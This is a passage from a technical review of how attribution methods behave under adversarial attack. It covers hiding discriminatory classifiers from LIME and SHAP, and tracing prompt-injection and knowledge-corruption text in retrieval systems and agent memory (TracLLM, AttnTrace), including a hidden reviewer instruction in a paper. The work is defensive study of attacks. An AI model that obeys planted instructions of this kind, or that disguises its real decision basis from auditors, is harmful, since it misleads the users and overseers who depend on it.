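Manna and Sett conclude that the gradient and integrated gradients are not sensitive enough. The two kinds of test give conflicting results for gradient × input, which changes a great deal under attack but does poorly when the words it ranks highest are removed. On tweets, the models were right only 52% and 54% of the time in a two-class task, so those results are weak evidence about explanations of a competent model.

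A more basic problem with the distance is that an explainer that returned random scores would clearly beat the gradient and roughly equal integrated gradients. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0, which gives a distance of about 0.5. The study doesn't include a random explainer as a control.

The distance can also be high because the two explanations are for different labels. Suppose four words contribute 2, 1, −1 and −1.5 to the label "positive". The sum is +0.5, so the model answers "positive". An attack on the first word lowers its contribution from 2 to 1.2, so the sum falls to −0.3 and the answer becomes "negative". The contributions to "positive" are now 1.2, 1, −1 and −1.5, in the same order as before, so $d=0$. But an explanation of the new answer uses contributions to "negative", which are −1.2, −1, 1 and 1.5. The order is reversed and $d=1$, although the other three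 words contribute the same amounts to "positive" as before.

This may explain part of the pattern in the results. In a two-class task, explainers with signed scores can produce such a reversal, but the gradient can't because it reports only the size of each slope. With more than two classes, the ranking for the new label need not be the reverse of the old one, and all the explainers except the gradient had lower distances on the news articles.

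Manna and Sett describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The example shows that it isn't necessary when applied to rankings, because a perfectly faithful explanation of a fixed label can keep the same order. If the scores add up to the model's output relative to a fixed reference, as they do for integrated gradients, at least one score must change when the output does. But this follows from arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the right score changed.

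A better test would keep the explained label fixed and check how the altered word's score changes. In the example, that score should fall by 0.8 and the other words' scores should stay the same, a pattern that a random map would almost never produce.

### When the prediction, the explanation or both change

An attack can change only the prediction, only the explanation, or both. Baniecki and Biecek describe deliberate attacks of all three kinds, but each outcome can also occur without anyone intending it, so the outcome alone isn't enough to judge the explainer.

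| What changes | Possible innocent cause | Possible deception |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prediction | One part's contribution crosses the threshold, but the ranking stays the same | The attack preserves the original explanation to hide the altered prediction |
| Only the explanation | The model reaches the same answer by another route, or the explainer is unstable | The attack replaces the explanation with a chosen one |
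| Both | The explanation follows the model's new reasoning | The attack alters the prediction and directs attention to an irrelevant part |

The last kind of deception, which the survey calls a red herring, would score well on adversarial sensitivity because the explanation changes along with the prediction, even though the new explanation points to the wrong place. Similarly, a test that rewards stability would favour an attack that preserves the old explanation. Such tests need to check where the explanation points as well as whether it changed.

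### Explanations that hide the real cause

The person who supplies a model may also want its explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a supplier can mislead users of two of the most widely used explainers. They started with classifiers that decided solely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. They then built disguised versions meant to make the same decisions on real records while LIME or SHAP attributed them to a harmless feature.

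The classifiers disguised to fool LIME agreed with the originals on every held-out record. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 100% of the records in the defendant and community data and 91% in the loan data. With the classifiers disguised to fool SHAP, SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first for 84% of the defendant records, 100% of the community records and 85% of the loan records. But these classifiers agreed with the originals on only 91%, 75% and 80% of held-out records in the same three datasets. Some of SHAP's explanations may therefore have been correct, because the disguised classifier really had decided differently. This objection does not apply to the LIME results.

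*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone who controls a network can modify it so that its gradient explanations closely match a chosen target map while its outputs stay approximately the same.

Ju and colleagues reply that such deceptions fail if the user knows the model's structure, and they see no compelling reason to use explainers without that knowledge. This is a good answer for developers examining their own models, but it doesn't help an outside auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. Slack and colleagues had that situation in mind, and *SHLIME* (2025), a later paper on defending LIME and SHAP, also assumes it. Baniecki and Biecek list several defences against this attack, but they cite experiments in which detecting a remote service's false explanations took an impractically large number of queries.

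An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use it, especially if the supplier would benefit from hiding its use. The auditor should also examine the model's decisions. The classifiers for the defendant data were meant to decide by race alone, so a simple table of their decisions by race would have shown the bias that LIME missed.

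## Tracing a language model's output to injected text

Many language-model systems answer questions from documents that the user did not write. A search assistant, for example, may retrieve web pages and pass them to the model along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can plant text in one of those pages may be able to influence the answer. The attack is called prompt injection if the planted text is an instruction to the model, and knowledge corruption if it is a false statement placed where the system will retrieve it.

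An investigator who finds a wrong answer wants to know which passage produced it. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with no attacker, in which Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its sources included a joke comment from Reddit. The researchers collected 303 comments from the same thread and ran their tracing method on them, using the small open model Llama 3.1-8B. When set to return a single comment, the method returned the joke.

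Tracing output to injected text is different from checking citations. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused the model to generate it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence causes the answer even though no source supports the answer.

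### How the methods score passages

Here the segments are the passages, and most methods compare probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ passages. For any subset $R$ of $N$, let $v(R)$ be the probability of the output being traced when the model's input is the question and only the passages in $R$.

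The alone-score of passage $i$ is $v(\{i\})$, the probability of the output when the model sees only that passage. It works badly when the model has to combine passages. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither passage alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

Leave-one-out starts from the full set of passages and measures $v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$, the fall in probability when passage $i$ is removed. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses the same comparison on a logarithmic scale. It argues that only an intervention can isolate the use of a document, because a document and an answer may be similar only because both concern the same question.

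The Shapley value, a passage's average effect over all orders of adding the passages, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R\cup\{i\}) - v(R)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in $R$ come before $i$. The values of all passages add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the total effect of the passages. The number of sets doubles with each extra passage, so *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the exact calculation as feasible only for small numbers of passages. The usual shortcut is to average over a few random orders.

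ContextCite adapts LIME to text. It deletes random selections of sentences and records the probability $p$ of the original output each time. It converts $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suits a linear formula better because it has no upper or lower limit. It then fits one weight per sentence, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given statement. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

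TracLLM reduces the number of runs by searching among groups of passages. To find the top five of 200 passages, it proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the passages in half repeatedly until there are more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25.
2. It scores each group as if it were a single passage and keeps the best five.
3. It halves those five groups and scores the resulting ten.
4. It repeats the last two steps until each remaining group is a single passage.

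TracLLM runs three searches, one with the alone-score, one with leave-one-out and one with a modified Shapley value. The modified Shapley value averages only the largest fifth of a group's effects across the sampled orders, because in many orders a relevant passage is added too early or too late to make a difference. Each search takes six rounds of scoring, with at most ten groups per round, and returns five passages with their scores. All other passages get 0. TracLLM then doubles the leave-one-out scores, takes the largest of each passage's three scores as its final score, and reports the five passages with the highest final scores.

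*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights instead. In a transformer, these determine how much each earlier token contributes to the representation of a later one. AttnTrace averages, over all layers and attention heads, the weights from the output tokens to each token of a passage. It then takes the mean of the five highest values in the passage, because attention concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, and is noisy elsewhere.

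Duplicates are also a problem for attention, because the weights from an output token add up to 1 within each attention head and are split among passages with similar content. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the largest weight, which is $1/m$ for $m$ tokens that the head represents identically. AttnTrace scores 30 random selections, each with 40% of the passages, so that the weight is split among fewer duplicates at once.

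These weights do not measure whether the output would change if a passage were removed. In the beer-review experiment described earlier, the classifier put very little attention on the words it must have used. Showing that AttnTrace finds causes therefore requires removing the passages it selects and checking whether the output changes.

### Five passages that each suffice

Suppose the model reads 50 passages and an attacker planted five of them. Any one of the five is enough to produce the wrong answer, so the model answers correctly only when all five are absent. Then $v(R)$ is 1 if $R$ contains at least one planted passage and 0 otherwise.

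Leave-one-out gives every planted passage a score of 0, because the other four still produce the wrong answer. The alone-score gives each of them 1. The Shapley value gives each 1/5, because a planted passage makes a difference only when it comes before the other four, which happens in one fifth of all orders. The output changes only if all five are removed, so an investigator who finds and deletes only four will still see the wrong answer.

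A linear fit to random selections does little better than leave-one-out. If each selection keeps a passage with probability one half, only 1 in 32 selections omits all five planted passages. If the fit uses the probabilities themselves and no penalty, each planted passage's weight approaches 1/16 as the number of selections grows. With just 32 selections, there is a 36% chance that every selection includes at least one planted passage, so the data contain no information about the effect of removing them all.

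The table compares these scores with a case in which two planted passages are both needed.

| Method | Any one of five suffices | Two are needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Alone-score | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Linear fit without penalty | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Average of the largest fifth of effects | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows why TracLLM's modification helps find planted passages. Each passage makes the full difference in at least a fifth of the orders, so it gets the full score in both cases. But the scores no longer add up to the total effect, and the investigator cannot tell from them whether one passage was enough or both were needed.

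Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values always finds the planted passages in both kinds of case, if it can return at least as many passages as were planted. The proof assumes that no other passage affects whether the model gives the output, so it doesn't cover answers that a genuine document also supports or that the model would have given without any documents.

### Precision and recall

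Wang, Zou and colleagues tested prompt injection on 100 long documents from each of three datasets: MuSiQue (questions that require several facts), NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). The average document length ranges from about 10,600 to 18,400 words across the datasets. They inserted the same instruction at five random places in each document and divided the text into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, they planted five false texts per question in the databases of three question-answering datasets, NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and the system retrieved 50 passages for each question.

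Wang, Geng and colleagues used the same tests, so the results are comparable. Every method returned five passages. Precision is the share of these that the answer key marks as planted, and recall is the share of marked passages that the method returned. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | MuSiQue: precision | Recall | Seconds per output | HotpotQA: precision and recall | Seconds per output |
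|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Alone-score | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Shapley, few orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Plain attention average | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
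| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

The MuSiQue results fit the five-passage example well. Leave-one-out finds almost nothing, and the alone-score matches TracLLM with a hundredth of the computation. The example also predicts the precision of Shapley values, which were computed from five random orders on this dataset. In each order, only the first planted passage gets credit, so five orders credit 3.4 different passages on average, for a predicted precision of 0.67. The measured precision was 0.68. With 20 orders, the predicted precision is 0.99 and the measured precision was 0.95, but the calculation took 1,876 seconds per output.

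A recall of 0.81 is close to the maximum of about 0.82 for a method that returns only five passages per document. The precision and recall figures imply that the answer key marks about 6.1 passages per document, probably because some of the five inserted copies cross passage boundaries.

Five identical instructions make the task easy for the alone-score. With a single planted instruction, its average recall over the three datasets was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for TracLLM. The gap was wider in a test on GPT-4o-mini where two planted texts had to work together. In the prompt-injection version of that test, the alone-score found 14% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 95%.

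Cohen-Wang and colleagues had reported that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. That is consistent with its precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue, because ranking one injected text first is easier than ranking five injected copies in the top five when the copies mask each other's effects.

### Removing the passages that a method finds

Both studies also deleted the returned passages and ran the model again. This test is closer to a recovery test than to a deletion test with grey filling, since deleting an inserted text largely restores the original document. The table gives TracLLM's results with three planted texts and five removed passages. An attack counts as successful if the output contains the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

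| Dataset | Success without an attack | Success with the attack | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| NQ | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS-MARCO | 9% | 39% | 16% |

Neither study reports what happens after removing five random passages. Doing so would probably have had little effect, because five passages drawn at random from 50 include all three planted ones only about once in 2,000 draws. The results are therefore good evidence that the returned sets contained what the attack needed. They do not show that every passage in a set mattered, since some of the five removed passages will usually be harmless when only three texts were planted.

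For the last three datasets, removal also does not recreate the situation before the attack, because the planted texts took places among the 50 retrieved passages that other documents would have filled in a clean search. This might explain part of the difference between 16% and 9% on MS-MARCO.

Wang, Geng and colleagues repeated the removal test on 12 models, including several whose attention weights are not public. For those, they used AttnTrace on Llama-3.1-8B to select passages, then deleted them from the other model's input. The attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of MuSiQue cases before removal and in none afterwards. On NQ, success fell from 42% to 4%, the same rate as without an attack. Llama's attention weights can't record what happened inside GPT-5, so they provided only a guess about which passages to delete. Running GPT-5 again without those passages confirmed the guess.

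In another test, they used a published paper that contained a hidden instruction to reviewers who use language models. GPT-4o-mini recommended the paper for acceptance, and AttnTrace, again running on Llama, ranked the segment with the instruction first in a text of more than 18,000 words. They do not report a review of the same paper without the instruction, so it is unclear whether the model would have recommended it anyway.

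When there may be more planted passages than the method returns, Wang, Zou and colleagues remove the top five, check whether the output has changed, and repeat if it has not. An investigator doesn't need to know how many passages were planted. With ten planted instructions in MuSiQue documents, this procedure took 2.11 rounds on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

### When a planted passage is not the cause

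The answer key for prompt injection marks a 100-word passage as malicious if any of its tokens overlap with the planted instruction. This presumably means tokens of the inserted copy itself, since otherwise a shared "the" would be enough to mark a passage. If a copy spans two passages, the key marks both, even if the second contains only the copy's last word.

The removal results suggest that many marked segments are not causes by themselves. When Wang, Zou and colleagues divided the documents into sentences, TracLLM's recall was only 0.54, so about three marked sentences per document remained after removal. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 1%, which means TracLLM had found nearly everything the attack needed despite its low recall. The remaining sentences were evidently not enough to produce the wrong answer, perhaps because they were fragments of instructions that no longer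 worked.

A planted text may also fail to produce the attacker's answer. On NQ, the model did not give the attacker's answer to half of the questions with three planted texts, so a tracing method should not have to name those texts as the cause of the model's output in these cases.

In other cases, the model would have made the same error anyway. On HotpotQA, the attacker's chosen answer appeared in 17% of outputs without an attack and in 68% with one. Up to a quarter of the apparent successes might therefore have occurred without the planted texts. An explanation that names a genuine document, or no document, could be correct in these cases but would still be penalized. Wang, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's own knowledge can contribute to an output, and suggest checking how probable the output is without any documents.

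A genuine passage can also lead to the same answer as a planted one. In one example, a planted instruction tells the model to give a certain release date for a television series, and an ordinary sentence states the same date. Either is enough to produce that answer, but an answer key based on what was planted would count only the instruction.

Some answer keys exclude such duplicates by design. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a benchmark of visual documents that masks parts of a page to find the part whose absence makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions, the benchmark kept 68% of those whose fact appeared only once and 37% of those whose fact also appeared elsewhere. The benchmark in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) accepts only the earliest step that committed the system to the action as the source, so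 a method that correctly found two independent causes could not report both.

An investigator can distinguish most of these cases with a few extra runs. They first run the model with no documents to see whether it makes the error anyway, then with all the highlighted passages removed, and then with just one of those passages put back at a time. If the error disappears when all the passages are removed and returns when any one is put back, as in the five-passage example, the passages are duplicates. If no single passage brings it back, the error depended on several together. A passage that has no effect alone or in combination with the others was probably highlighted by mistake.

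### Labels that come from rerunning the model

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) define the answer key by testing whether removing a text changes the model's answer, rather than by marking whatever the experimenter planted. They give a model a question and a text that supports a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. If the model gives that answer, they remove the text and ask the question four more times. The text counts as influential if the answer returns at most once and as non-influential if it returns at least three times. They leave out cases where it returns twice.

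These labels distinguish planted text that changed the answer from planted text that only agreed with it. When the researchers applied them to RAMDocs, a collection of retrieved documents that includes misinformation, they found too few cases to evaluate in which the misinformation had changed the answer. False text in the input was therefore a poor sign that the text had determined the answer.

They then asked models to name any supplied information on which their answer depended. They scored the responses by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Most rarely named a suggestion that had changed their answer, while two often named suggestions that had made no difference. Training on labels from the removal test raised the score of Qwen3-8B,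 a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86, and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on longer passages written to argue for a wrong answer.

The definition removes one text at a time, so it has the same weakness as leave-one-out. All five planted passages in the earlier example would count as non-influential. This matters little for most of the experiments, which supply a single text, but the labels would be misleading for an attack with several copies. Removing sets of texts would solve the problem but would require many more runs.

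### Agents that take actions

An agent is a language-model system that uses tools, for example to read email or transfer money, so injected text can affect what it does as well as what it writes. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested an agent that works with health records and consults a memory of earlier cases. They used five published methods to plant three harmful entries in this memory. The attacks succeeded 74% to 93% of the time. After the researchers deleted the five entries that TracLLM ranked highest, the success rate fell to between 0% and 7%.

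Whether external text caused an agent's action is a separate question from whether the action is legitimate. *AttriGuard* (2026) defines an injection by what the external text causes the agent to do next rather than by its wording. But as *AgentSentry* (2026) points out, the same action may follow from the user's request or from external text. Legitimate work also depends on external text. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the result has to influence the payment.

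In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a causal score that uses leave-one-out to compare the support for an action from the user's request with the support from outside text. A lower score looks more like an attack. In 24 matched cases, they moved one necessary value, such as the account number, from the user's request to the result of a legitimate tool, without changing the action. The score fell in all 24 cases with both of the models used to compute it, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma.

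An unauthorised payment to someone else scored worse than the authorised payment that relied on the tool, but only by 0.53 and 0.46 on average. The score correctly tracked the source of the value, since almost all of its change came from the value that had moved. But it was a poor test of whether an action was authorised, catching only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma at thresholds that raised no false alarms. An investigator who has found the influential text therefore still has to compare the action with what the user asked for.

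Agents also act over many steps, and an injection may cause harm many steps after it enters. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and reruns the later steps. It counts a step as responsible if any of several proposed corrections leads to success. This finds steps where someone could have repaired the run, which may come after the step where the injected text entered. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model choose again at a given step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. To test an injection specifically, the replacement should remove the planted text without improving anything else in the step.

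In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can read a finished transcript and tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent's state at an intermediate point, change only the history the agent sees, and let it continue. They also show that restoring the state is harder than it seems. In a simulated environment where tools failed at random, they saved 24 states and ran a fixed script from each instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

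The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all 24 states matched the original run. The final results of the tasks were the same throughout, so checking only those would have missed the problem. In a study of injected text, a mismatch like this could look like an effect of removing the text. Replaying the run with the injected text still in place shows how much it changes for other reasons.

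The restart point also determines which effect a replay measures. Suppose an injected instruction made an agent delete a file, and the task failed ten steps later because the file was missing. If the investigator removes the instruction from the agent's history but restarts the agent after the deletion, the file is still missing, so the task may fail again even though the instruction caused the failure. To measure the instruction's whole effect, the investigator has to restart the agent from before it read the instruction.

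## Explaining why the change worked

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" written across it. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, labels it a goose. A correct attribution map would highlight the writing, but it would look the same whether the model had read the word or had mistaken the strokes of the letters for part of a bird. If the model had read the word, the map still wouldn't show which parts of the model carried the word to the output.

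An explanation of an adversarial prediction can identify the altered region, the feature the model detected there, or the internal computation that turned this feature into an output. The tests in the earlier sections mostly concern the region. Identifying the feature or the computation requires different evidence, and is harder when the perturbation is invisible than when it is a written word.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

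Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many perturbations work because they contain real evidence for the wrong class. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it uses any pattern that helps predict the label, even one people can't see. If a faint texture predicts "cat" as well as ears and tails do, training doesn't favor the ears and tails.

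They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it count against the correct label.

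To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They assigned each training photograph a new class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They perturbed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier predicted the new class.
3. They labelled the perturbed photograph with that class and trained a new classifier on the relabelled images alone.
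4. They tested the new classifier on clean photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set consists of dogs labelled "cat" and similar mistakes. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, learning from them would not help the new classifier recognise a real cat. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
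|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled with a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled with a fixed wrong class for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible content in that training set consistently predicts the wrong label. A classifier that relied on visible content would label a clean image of a dog as a cat and do worse than guessing.

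The random version is easier to dispute. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features that leaked into the perturbed images could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. That still leaves most of the accuracy to other features.

### Whether every adversarial example is of this kind

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) exploited the quirks of a single network by searching for perturbations that would fool one CIFAR-10 classifier but not ten others trained on the same data. These perturbations fooled the intended network in 98.6% of cases, but caused the same error in a newly trained network in only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations.

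When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own perturbations, the new classifier was right on only 2.5% of clean images. It had learned the visible content instead, and gave 75.9% of the images the shifted label that their class had carried in training. These perturbations therefore contained almost nothing that generalised.

His results for ordinary perturbations were less clear than the original results. When the attack limited the change to each pixel, the new classifier gave the true label for 23.7% of clean images and the shifted label for 40.4%. When the attack limited the total size of the change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The invisible pattern had some influence in both cases, but it outweighed the visible content only in the second.

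In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs in this sense. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and partly cause the problem. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, in which a perturbation fools several networks when those networks have learned the same brittle pattern. In their own experiment, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also the ones the original perturbations fooled most often.

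In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether these patterns should be called features of the data at all. They built one set of images that contained only the robust features used by a classifier and another that contained only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set, with and without labels, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, networks trained with labels on the non-robust images reached 64.5% of the accuracy of those trained on natural images. Diffusion models, which learn without labels to restore noisy images, reached only 14.1%. With the robust images, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

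Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This conclusion matters more for a theory of what images contain than for explaining a particular error. If a classifier trained with labels relied on a shortcut, the shortcut is part of the explanation, even if it would be useless to a diffusion model.

None of these experiments shows which kind of perturbation fooled a classifier on one particular image. If several independently trained networks make the same error on that image, the cause is more likely to be a pattern they share than a quirk of one network.

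### What a heatmap can show of such a pattern

A heatmap assigns an amount to each location, but an invisible pattern may be an arrangement of many small changes. Suppose a network's "cat" score is $\sum_i p_i x_i$ and its "ship" score is $\sum_i q_i x_i$, where every $p_i$ and $q_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the two arrangements differ. One attack raises the "cat" score by adding $\epsilon p_i$ to each pixel $x_i$, and another raises the "ship" score by adding $\epsilon q_i$.

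An explainer that compares the first attacked image with the clean original gives each pixel a score of $p_i \cdot \epsilon p_i = \epsilon$. For the second image, it gives each pixel $q_i \cdot \epsilon q_i = \epsilon$. Both maps are exactly correct, but they are the same uniform grey. They show that the evidence is spread evenly over the image, but not that the network responded to a different pattern in each case. If a pattern were concentrated in one corner, the map would show its location but not the pattern itself.

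Ilyas and colleagues argue more broadly that as long as models rely on non-robust features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that methods that make explanations look more natural may hide the evidence the model used. Their argument is convincing for explanations that have to depict the evidence, but a description of the evidence's role can be understandable without a picture. For example, "a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which other networks also treat as evidence for a cat" would be an accurate explanation if tests on other networks supported it.

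### Naming the feature in words

Two papers from 2019 tried to describe what a network detected in an attacked image by using attributes, which are visible properties such as "blue head". *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a painted bunting that was classified as a herring gull after an attack. The method returned "red belly" and "blue head" for the clean photograph and "white belly" and "white head" for the attacked one, although the bird looked the same in both.

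In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) trained a second classifier to convert the internal features of an image classifier, ResNet-152, into a list of attribute values. The second classifier picks the class whose human-written list is the closest match. A separate object detector draws boxes around the parts of the image where it finds the attributes that changed most. They applied this method to images of 50 animal classes and 200 bird species, and to a third collection with 230 classes.

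Both papers claim that saliency maps (also called attribution maps) often fail to show what went wrong in an attacked image. Their example is a red-winged blackbird that the network classified as a red-faced cormorant after the attack. The maps for the clean and attacked photographs look much alike, but the attributes changed from "orange wing" to "red head". One example can't establish how often the maps fail. Both maps could also be right, since a network may use the same parts of a bird in both photographs but detect different features there.

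The attributes are also flawed as an explanation, because each class has a fixed list of them and the second classifier learned to match images to those lists. If an attack moves the internal features towards "herring gull", the predicted attributes will tend to move towards the gull's list. "White head" may then be little more than the wrong label in other words.

The second classifier also often predicted a different species from the network it was meant to explain. A weak attack reduced the original network's accuracy on birds from 81% to 31%, but the attribute classifier's accuracy fell only about 20 points from 76.9%. So for at least roughly a quarter of the photographs, the attributes still indicated the right species when the network predicted a wrong one, which means they can't explain the error. A stronger test would change the internal features that represent "white head" and check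 whether the original network stops predicting "herring gull".

### The same patch in different places

Even a feature with a clear name may not be enough to explain an error, because its effect can depend on the rest of the image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) measured this dependence with ten existing adversarial patches. Its benchmark, PatchMap, records more than 100 million predictions by a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, with the patches pasted at many positions and in three sizes. Each patch's content stays the same, so any difference between positions in one photograph comes from what the patch covers and what surrounds it.

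A "plate" patch 50 pixels wide changed the label from at least one position in 84% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly. At a random position, the same patch changed the label in 39%. For a patch based on a guitar, the figures were 94% and 32%. An explanation that mentions only the patch would not show why it succeeded at one position and failed at another.

Part of the effect may come from the patch hiding the object, regardless of what the patch depicts. PatchMap counts any change of label as a success, including changes caused only by hiding the object. Placing the plate patch over the object raised its success rate from 39% to 46%, which fits this explanation. Pasting plain grey squares at the same positions would show how many of the errors come from covering the object alone.

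Covering is a less likely explanation for the smallest patches, which were 10 pixels wide and took up 0.2% of the image. In about 70% of the photographs, a patch of this size still changed the label in at least one position. But there were many positions to try, and a photograph already close to another label may need very little disturbance.

### Following a written word through an image model

Recent work on CLIP comes closest to giving all three answers for one kind of attack. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied how five versions of the model processed photographs with the name of a wrong class written on them. CLIP's image network is a transformer whose layers each contain several attention heads. Each head copies information between image patches and a summary token, which the model uses to classify the image.

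Hufe and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to identify the object and the written word from the summary token after each layer. Accuracy rose gradually for the object, but it rose abruptly for the word in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time. This shows that the information was present, but not that it caused the error.

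To find the heads responsible, the researchers put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on that area. They then switched off the heads with the highest share one by one, keeping a head off only if this made the model more accurate on images with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1%. In the end, they had switched off at most 10.1% of any model's heads.

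The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, with the models in order of size. The last column compares the accuracy regained with the accuracy lost because of the written words.

| CLIP version | No added words | Misleading words | Misleading words, heads off | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 73% |
| L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 73% |
| H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 72% |
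| G | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 60% |
| Big-G | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 72% |

These heads account for most of the effect, but between 27% and 40% of the loss remains. Some of that may not involve reading, because a word also covers part of the picture. In another test, Hufe and colleagues adjusted how strongly the selected heads attended to the image. The attack grew stronger as these heads attended more to the patches and weaker as they attended less. This graded effect is better evidence of cause than where the heads attend.

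Liu and colleagues looked for text-reading heads without using class labels. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head, which breaks its activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active for any one image. Some patterns responded to images of the same subject, such as Siamese cats, while others responded to images that shared only similar writing. One score measured how similar the images that activated a pattern were, and another measured how strongly the pattern depended on the patches that contained text. In the later layers, both scores identified largely the same text-reading heads.

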